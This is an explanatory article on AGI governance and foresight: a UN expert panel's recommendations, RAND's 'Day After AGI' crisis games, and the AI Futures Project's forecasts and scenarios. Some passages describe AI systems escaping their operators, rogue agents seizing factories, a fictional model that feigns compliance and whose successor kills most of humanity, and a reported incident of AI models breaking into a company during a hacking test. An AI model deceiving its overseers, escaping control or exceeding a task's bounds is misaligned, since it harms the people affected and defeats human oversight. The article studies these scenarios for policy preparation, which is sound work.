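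The panel published its report in May 2025. It thought that AGI might well arrive within the decade, and that a race between countries and companies was making accidents, misuse and loss of control more likely. It asked the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and consider four measures:

- **An observatory** would track progress towards AGI and give governments early warnings.
- **A certification system** would set standards for secure and trustworthy AGI.
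- **A framework convention**, a treaty that leaves details to later agreements, would divide systems into tiers of risk and set limits that developers must not cross.
- **A feasibility study** would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The panel was more cautious about an agency than the Millennium Project, which had called for one outright in its 2023 press release. The panel's caution is consistent with the Delphi survey, in which fewer than half of the participants expected a UN agency to be highly effective.

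The council's chairman sent the report to the president of the General Assembly. According to The Millennium Project's announcement, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), discussions about carrying out its recommendations were under way. But no member state had voted for the report, and it was not binding. News coverage could easily mislead readers about the report's status. NDTV's headline, *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, attributed the warning to the UN itself.

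### What the UN has done since

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts serving three-year terms, according to Geo News' *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025). The Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every country. Glenn's panel deserves little credit for either, because both came from the Global Digital Compact, which governments had adopted in September 2024. His panel had even suggested that its proposed observatory draw on the scientific panel's expertise.

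Glenn met members of the council in New York in September 2025 and attended a dinner for the new president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock. He wrote in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025) that the guests discussed the AGI report, UN reform and the choice of the next secretary-general. That week Baerbock launched the Global Dialogue with a speech on AI in general, including its use in detecting cancer (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025).

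The United Nations announced that more than 2,600 people had applied to join the scientific panel. The secretary-general's proposed members included specialists in public health and child development as well as machine learning. The panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. At the launch, the secretary-general told governments not to wait for a final version before acting (United Nations (2026)).

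The new panel could do part of the observatory's job, but it covers AI as a whole. As of October 2026 there is no public sign of the special session, the convention or the feasibility study. Wood, one of the scenario authors, welcomed the report in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on his blog dw2, but said he was pessimistic that the General Assembly would ever give the subject enough attention. He urged readers to lobby their foreign ministries.

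The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, also urged governments to prepare for AGI, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. One of its workshops, described in *AI National Security Scenarios*, had concluded that governments should plan for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Governments can accept this advice without agreeing on whether or when AGI will arrive.

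### Can governments regulate something so hard to define?

Several participants in the Delphi survey doubted that anyone could separate AGI from other AI clearly enough to govern it. One predicted that a UN division for narrow AI would conflict with a division for AGI because the definitions would keep changing. When the former presidents called for the expert panel in 2024, they conceded that "There is no universally accepted definition of AGI", but said that most experts agree on its main features. An AGI would be a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve many new problems at least about as well as people do.

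Glenn's definitions of AGI have varied. The survey invitation required only that AGI develop new strategies for new problems, at or beyond human ability. The 2024 results added learning, editing code and acting autonomously, while the 2025 announcement referred to matching or surpassing human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a review for the council, divided AGI into three stages, starting with systems that equal or surpass people in diverse cognitive tasks.

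These differences matter for licensing, because a company has to know whether it needs a licence. The 2024 results gave the example of an AGI that looks up data, telephones people and rewrites its own code to gain the abilities it needs for a task. By 2026, AI agents could search databases, make calls and write new programs for their own use, but the Millennium Project still described AGI as yet to come. A regulator who relied on the 2024 example might require licences for these agents, while one who relied on the 2025 definition might not.

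The convention's proposed tiers offer a better answer because inspectors could test for specific abilities without deciding whether a system counted as AGI. A treaty could require stricter controls once a system can, for instance, copy itself to other computers without permission or substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Governments would still have to agree on the tests and let outsiders run them, and the panel left those details for later negotiations.

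## RAND's "Day After AGI" games

The Millennium Project asked people which rules they would want before anyone builds AGI. Researchers at RAND, which has advised the American government on defence since the 1940s, expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises rather than in advance. So they write imaginary crises and ask officials, former officials and analysts to handle them in a two-hour meeting.

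According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, this work dates to December 2023, and its main question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now runs the games.

### From nuclear weapons to computer networks

RAND researchers developed the "Day After" exercise just after the Cold War, while studying what the United States should do if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force. More than 200 people took part, from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and research organisations in Washington. In each series someone used nuclear weapons, and teams had to advise an imaginary president. One series dealt with rival nuclear commands in the former Soviet Union, and the others with the Middle East,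 Korea and South Asia. Participants mostly wanted to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises. They were more willing to fight in the Middle East and Korea, but strongly preferred not to use nuclear weapons there.

RAND wanted to find out what Washington's policy staff thought and which options they would probably propose. The method suits that aim well because the participants belonged to that group.

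In 1995 RAND used the method to study attacks on computer networks, in support of a new Defense Department board. Between January and June, senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries played six versions of a crisis in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) concluded in *Strategic Information Warfare* that the government might not know when such an attack was under way or who was behind it, and that it needed a single office close to the president to take charge. Players in the AGI games raised similar problems thirty years later. The government may never have solved them, or any group that spends two hours discussing an unexplained attack may raise the same questions about who is responsible and who should lead the response.

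*Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a post on a blog about gaming, describes a classic Day After game as having three parts. Players respond to a crisis, then review its consequences and how well their measures worked. Finally, they go back to the time before the crisis and ask what governments could have done to prepare. The blogger thought this last part set the method apart from other crisis exercises. RAND's AGI games have two turns, and only some sessions also go back to the time before the crisis.

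### What happens in a session

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a session. "Infinite Potential" is the platform on which RAND runs these games.

Between 10 and 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security advisor. Players need no preparation, and they speak for the department they represent but don't have to imitate its head. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Except where the script differs, players assume that politics, technology and security weaknesses are much as they are today.

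In the first turn, an expert briefs the group using invented intelligence reports and public information. The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. Players ask questions, discuss what the president should try to achieve, and consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide, and are taking control of factories. The players advise the president again, then review their first recommendations.

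A notetaker records the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they wanted. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and write an after-action report.

In Robot Insurgency, players' advice depended on who was responsible for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war, and wanted a response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States could hardly do both, so players asked for faster ways to trace an attack and for a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly infected data centres.

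Players in all four sessions also wanted to counterattack the AI, but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that civilians might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

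### Cyber Surprise

The Cyber Surprise scenario starts with American intelligence agencies losing their long-standing access to Chinese computer networks, which relied on flaws in the networks' software. The agencies learn that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse code, write it and repair its weaknesses. As LING MAO comes into use, the software flaws disappear at unprecedented speed.

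Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its communications and computer chip production. The evidence points towards China but is inconclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

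*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's summary of RAND's report on six sessions in 2025, describes players as strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use whatever access remained. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. The players had no reliable information about what LING MAO could do and did not know how far comparable American systems had progressed.

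Several players described their position as "use it or lose it". If American agencies could get into 100 Chinese networks and LING MAO closed a third of the remaining routes each day, a president who waited three days for better intelligence would have only about 30 left. Players also feared that China's advantage would last, which made the risk of retaliation seem more acceptable.

But an agency that uses its access for sabotage is likely to reveal it, and then loses a way to find out who launched the attacks. China's repairs to its own software are also defensive, even if they make American spying much harder. And if an American company has a similar system, the United States could repair its own networks and look for new flaws in China's, so the balance might not shift for long. Players could not judge this because they did not know what American models could do. Their wish for better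 information about American AI companies therefore seems at least as important as their wish for better information about China.

The game's design also made escalation easy to recommend. All the players were on the American side, and RAND had written the second turn in advance, so nobody who recommended sabotage had to face a Chinese response to it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about crisis games in the 1960s, thought a real game needed at least two groups making decisions without full knowledge of each other's plans. Otherwise it could not produce the bluffs, threats and misunderstandings that are a large part of what makes escalation dangerous.

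Schelling also pointed out that the designer of a puzzle picture cannot tell how hard it is to see the hidden face, because he put it there, so he has to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, RAND's staff could not know by themselves how readily "use it or lose it" would occur to other people. They now know that it occurs to experienced people within two hours, and officials could prepare counterarguments in advance.

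In another scenario with similar results, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has built AGI and asks for government help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The game showed how much the players' recommendations depended on these beliefs, but it could not test whether the beliefs were correct.

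### The published series

RAND has published reports on single scenarios and others that combine several.

| Subject | Games | When RAND ran them | Possible repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | By October 2025 | None evident |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Over two months from spring 2025 | None evident |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | The five-scenario report also covers Cyber Surprise |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | By April 2026 | None evident |
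| Five scenarios on loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | See the rows on Cyber Surprise, Europe and the economy |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | The five-scenario report includes European Energy |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | None evident |
| Economic and social effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | The five-scenario report also covers Business and Civil Society |
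| Exercises for European officials | 3 | By July 2026 | Unclear |

The numbers add up to 105, but this is not the number of separate games. For example, an autumn 2025 session of Business and Civil Society could count towards both reports that cover 26 games.

Rich Girven, who works on the project at RAND, wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the sessions averaged at least 13 players, which fits the usual group size. RAND's later web page *"Day After" AGI Games* claims "hundreds" of simulations. If that means at least 200, these reports cover at most slightly more than half of them.

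The five-scenario report has the widest range. According to RAND, it is about a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. Besides Cyber Surprise, European Energy, and Business and Civil Society, it covers a scenario called Remote Control and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. In the European report, RAND set out to identify what Europe would need in such crises. That report covers both games held in Europe and games with European scenarios, so the players were not necessarily in Europe.

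The 26 economic and social games had players from government, business, civil society and research organisations. The main worry in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* is that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs before retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. Tax revenue could fall at the same time. When a company replaces an employee with software, the government loses the tax on her wages and may have to pay her benefits, while the company's extra profit may be taxed more lightly or in another country. Players also feared that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight.

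The report recommends monitoring the labour market more closely and having legislators authorise emergency spending in advance. For example, a law might raise unemployment payments automatically once job losses pass a certain level. The report suggests small trials of shorter working weeks and a universal basic income. These proposals are easier to act on than a general warning about unemployment, but their cost and effectiveness cannot be estimated from a discussion game.

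In the seven Societal Warfare games, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, and the crisis escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear lines of communication to federal agencies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* therefore recommends deciding in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state lines, and tracing attacks with allies.

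*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games about biological weapons, with 119 participants. The games began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, which caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to detecting outbreaks early. Early detection would also help against a natural pandemic, so even a government that doubts the scenario could see the value of the recommendation.

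### Tsunami

RAND has also developed Tsunami, a game about how AGI might change relations between countries. Players deal with the decisions of national leaders as countries develop AGI and introduce it into their societies, rather than managing a single emergency as in the Day After games. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) says the problems players face include economic, military and cultural ones.

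Tsunami is therefore better suited to questions about a gradual transition, such as how a country's AI policy affects its neighbours' choices. It also requires more assumptions. A Day After scenario needs to be believable for a week or so, but Tsunami's designers have to decide how AGI would affect whole economies and armies, which nobody has yet seen happen. RAND presents the paper as lessons on how countries might behave and how to design such games.

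### Who the players were

Smith and colleagues give an unusually clear breakdown of the players in the four Robot Insurgency sessions. The totals in this table are sums of their figures. "Principals" here means people who have held senior decision-making posts.

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
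| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About a third of the players had worked in government. Only one of the 12 in the third session had, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former official. The report combines the results, so readers learn that players in all four sessions wanted something, but usually not whether an official or a junior analyst asked for it. A former deputy secretary who says that the government has no plan for shutting down infected machines is more likely to know than a junior analyst who says the same.

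The team looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added people whom invitees and RAND's experts recommended. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable players, but it favours people who already take AGI seriously. The Societal Warfare games included law students playing cabinet members, and the students' choices are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do.

### What the games can and cannot show

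Tabletop games are good for finding gaps that a planner writing alone might miss. A group that tries to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure soon discovers that it has no list of what to disconnect, that private companies own much of the equipment and that nobody has agreed who can give the order. An agency can check afterwards whether the list or the legal power exists.

The games cannot show how likely a crisis is, because RAND decides in advance that one happens. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". But players may leave with a different view of the odds. Robert Levine, an early critic of crisis games, warned that they could make a plausible event seem probable, and psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. Molander and colleagues noted that participants in the 1995 exercises almost always came to see the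 threat as more serious while they played. This may be because they learned something true about the threat or because the story became more vivid.

Levine also objected to "ersatz people", meaning players who differ from the officials they represent. Even a former official playing her old job has no voters, no exhausted staff and no risk of starting a real war. His third worry was that readers would treat the results as evidence. RAND gives them some reason to do so in its summary of the Societal Warfare games, where it says players "found" that hostile messages succeed when people already distrust the government and AI companies. Players in a meeting room can suggest such a claim about public opinion but cannot establish it.

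William Jones, who designed games at RAND, answered some of Levine's objections in 1964. He thought a designer could produce a useful scenario set three or four years ahead by starting with current newspapers and adding future equipment. The AGI games use almost the same method over a shorter period. It keeps the politics realistic but can exaggerate the danger. In Robot Insurgency, the attackers have extraordinary AI, while players assume that the country's defences are about as weak as they are now. LING MAO in Cyber Surprise shows how much this assumption matters, because there the same kind of progress makes networks much harder to break into.

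The prepared courses of action may influence the results too. According to the blog that published *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*, Peter deLeon, another RAND researcher, warned in 1973 that a list of options could discourage players from thinking of their own, and that a designer might unconsciously make some options look better than others. RAND's notetakers also listen for missing capabilities and playbooks, so unsurprisingly every after-action report finds some. RAND's researchers favour such planning anyway. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* urges the government to prepare for contingencies such as losing control of an AI. The specific gaps that players identify are therefore more informative than the general conclusion that the country needs more plans.

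So far, players have mostly told RAND what they think would help. RAND could learn more by giving some groups a capability that others lack. Smith and colleagues suggest that future sessions might let players trace the attack quickly. If those players still disagreed about China, better tracing would look less valuable than earlier groups assumed.

### Funding and review

Smith and colleagues report that the Robot Insurgency work was funded by RAND's operating income and gifts from supporters, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. The five-scenario report gives a similar list, but uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, and omits Tallinn. Tsunami also received funding from philanthropic gifts. The Societal Warfare and economic reports list RAND's own resources, including unrestricted gifts and its long-term investment fund.

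RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Their funding could still affect which subjects it can afford to study, and several of these donors have long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

RAND says all its research reports are peer reviewed. The Robot Insurgency report thanks two reviewers by name and calls them colleagues, whereas a journal would normally choose outsiders. The Tsunami paper belongs to a different series, which RAND says offers perspectives on policy issues. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and people then checked the result. This is practical with 26 sets of notes, but a summary of common themes can easily omit an unusual objection from one well-informed player.

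### Did any government use the results?

The Air Force paid for the nuclear exercises, and the 1995 games supported a Defense Department board, so both had an official customer. RAND started the AGI games on its own initiative, though officials have taken part. The Robot Insurgency team invited people from the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Some of the current officials who came were responsible for making or carrying out policy.

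Governments have been most closely involved in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. RAND's European branch developed the sessions with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the first turn, they could put pressure on its developer. In the second, they lost that leverage when a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could copy and run.

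The officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They wanted agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency, and experts of their own to test models. These results carry more weight than similar ones from analysts, because the players were describing problems they might have to solve.

In July 2026, members of two House committees played a similar game about AI and cyberattacks, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Red Kraken* mentions a real incident disclosed that month, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The models were trying to complete the test, whereas the agents in Robot Insurgency had no known motive. But OpenAI itself revealed what its models had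 done, which supports the players' view that governments would depend on companies for information.

In its accounts of the AGI games, RAND does not name any law, budget or emergency plan that a government adopted because of them. Officials may have used what they learned without saying so, since governments keep many crisis plans secret. Public evidence shows that RAND has reached people who could act on its recommendations, but not that they have done so.

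## The AI Futures Project and its published scenarios

The AI Futures Project writes whole stories, from today's chatbots to superintelligence, and publishes them online, whereas RAND's staff write the opening of a crisis and ask players what to do next. The AI Futures Project has produced two long scenarios. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes how AI might develop if companies and governments kept racing one another. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, sets out what the group thinks governments should do instead.

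Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post in which he imagined the next few years of AI one at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of what then happened, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there.

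The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit with seven people listed on its website. Eli Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen did research at MIRI and founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. The AI Futures Project's money comes mainly from one large donor, whom the group does not name, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also gave money to RAND's AGI games.

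### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content, and Alexander helped with the prose. They wrote the story up to mid-2025, asked what would probably follow, wrote the next period, and continued until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again.

This method makes it harder to skip an awkward step. A company in the story cannot train a huge model before it has the chips, and a government cannot react to something it hasn't heard about. But a story with many steps is unlikely to come true as written. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is about 11%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland made the same point about the goal that the story's AI acquires, recalling that he gave it a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% because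 an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict.

*AI 2027* also drew on tabletop exercises. Its credits mention more than a dozen, with hundreds of participants, while its introduction gives the number as about 25. Players take roles such as the American president, China's leaders, the head of an AI company and the AIs themselves, so, unlike in RAND's Day After games, a player can respond as China or as the AI.

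The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, and by March OpenBrain has AI that writes code better than any human. Later that year it builds Agent-4, a model that can also do the research. *AI 2027*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Agent-4 as hostile to its makers' aims but pretending to comply. Its monitors find evidence of this, the news leaks, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

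The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the AIs kill nearly everyone a few years later. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes Agent-4 out of service, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds its models so that people can read their reasoning. Humans survive, but a small group controls the superintelligence. The authors finished the race ending before they wrote the hopeful one.

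Five research papers accompany the story. They forecast how much computing power companies will have, when AI will be able to do all the coding, how quickly superintelligence will follow, what goals AIs will develop, and how well companies can protect their models from theft. The paper on coding has drawn the most criticism, because almost everything that happens in the story's 2027 depends on its forecast.

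### Forecasting the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will be developed. An AI would qualify if a company with 100 research engineers could run 3,000 copies of it on 5% of the company's computing budget, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The AI does not have to decide which experiments are worth doing.

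The simpler of their two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about that long.

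The forecasters then estimated how quickly the horizon doubles. It had doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points. They settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2.5 and 9.

They disagreed about how long a horizon would be enough. Nikola Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months of work. He pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so an AI that could handle month-long tasks could probably automate much of the research with a little help. Lifland chose ten years. He thought six months would be enough on real tasks, measured against the best engineers. But METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and people new to METR's code took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff to fix problems in it.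 An AI with a ten-year horizon on METR's tests might therefore manage only much shorter projects at a company.

These numbers allow a rough calculation. The forecasters count working time, so 1.5 months is about 250 hours, or 1,000 times 15 minutes, which takes ten doublings to reach. Ten years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, and takes a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, ten doublings take 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028.

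Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that the doublings might speed up, because going from one month to two may need fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. Lifland put the chance of a speed-up at 45% and Jurkovic put it at 40%, and in those cases each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The table shows the date for both required lengths, with steady and with shrinking doubling times.

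| First doubling time | 1.5 months, steady | 10 years, steady | 1.5 months, shrinking | 10 years, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | April 2027 | August 2028 | July 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 9 months | September 2032 | Mid-2037 | Early 2030 | May 2031 |

The dates in the table range from July 2026, which has already passed, to 2037, even though every doubling time is within the forecasters' range. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, raising the requirement from 1.5 months to ten years delays the date by 28 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same change delays it by only eight months. In every column, a doubling time twice as long makes the whole wait twice as long.

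The full model added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. It also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. The forecasters ran the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from their ranges, and Lifland's median was August 2027.

### What the tests leave out

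Their other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts had up to eight hours to attempt. The forecasters expected AI to match the best humans on it in about 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates.

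| Gap (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

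These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The largest disagreement is about working without feedback. In RE-Bench an AI can check its score at any time, and the AIs did so roughly ten times as often as the human experts. An engineer working on a vaguely described project has no such score. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which argues for a later date, stresses that a system that writes about 500 lines of code in a controlled test may be far from one that can do all of a company's coding. Lifland admitted that AI had often done well on tasks that are easy to check but had less practical effect than he and others expected.

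Taking into account factors outside the models as well, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, Jurkovic 2028 and FutureSearch 2033. FutureSearch (2025) later preserved its page on these disagreements as a record. In the story the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than all three medians. The authors could still defend the date because their models had 2027 as one of the most likely single years, and a forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its peak. But a story can show only one date, and many readers took the title as the group's prediction.

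### Criticism and corrections

The most detailed criticism of the model came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes online under a pseudonym. One objection concerned its shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. Under that assumption, AI can do tasks of any length by December 2028, including ones that would take a person a million years. The starting point also hardly matters. If AI in March 2025 had managed 15-second tasks, one-sixtieth of the real length, it would still reach 1.5-month tasks in the spring of 2028, about seven months later than in the table.

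Lifland and Jurkovic's paper now includes several replies and corrections. In May 2025, after comments from another reader, Lifland made accelerating doublings less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. He said that anyone who lowered the starting horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration. He also assumed that research would reach diminishing returns sooner. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the simpler method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the gaps method.

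The code also contained a mistake. The forecasters wanted AI's effect on the pace of research to grow slowly at first. In their example, an AI that made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end should have made it 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The program gave 3.06, which made the median forecast about nine months too early. A graph the forecasters had shared to illustrate the trend also contained an error.

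The authors kept the general approach, but in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. They argued that this is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is a reasonable defence of making the forecast, but relying on judgement also means that the thousands of simulations mostly show what follows from the forecasters' guesses. The same month, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, in large part because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point.

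### How the 2025 predictions turned out

Few of the other organisations that planned for the Singularity have gone back to check their forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the pace of change in reality with the pace in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

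| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (from 72%) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for a leading company in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading AI company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |
| AI noticeably faster at helping with AI research | Behind schedule |
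| Growth in computing power | Mostly on schedule, but probably no much larger training run |

The authors calculated the headline figure by averaging the categories of prediction, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Taken individually, the predictions average 75%, with a median of 84%. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace of a typical old-model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph. The mark for research help is low partly because the authors reduced their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the time of publication. They did so after METR ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

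The predictions in words did better, though some were easy. The authors admit that their account of how companies train a chatbot was already true in April 2025. They correctly predicted that agents would be able to run errands online but would struggle to find users, and that coding agents would change programmers' work. A commenter complained that the prediction that companies would update models "frequently" was too vague to grade. The authors also graded their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet that lets others check the numerical part.

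In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors thought it was more likely to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and then earlier again. In February 2026 his median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By late July Kokotajlo expected AI to take over all of AI research, a harder task, by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The scenario's next predictions can be checked at the end of 2026, when it expects a leading company to have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion.

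### *AI 2040: Plan A*

Larsen was the lead author of the second scenario. The other authors were Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. They spent most of a year on the scenario. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

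In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the plan in detail. In outline, the two governments:

1. Declare where their AI chips are and stop training new models. *AI 2040 transparency plan* puts this halt at about six months in 2029.
2. Take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect.
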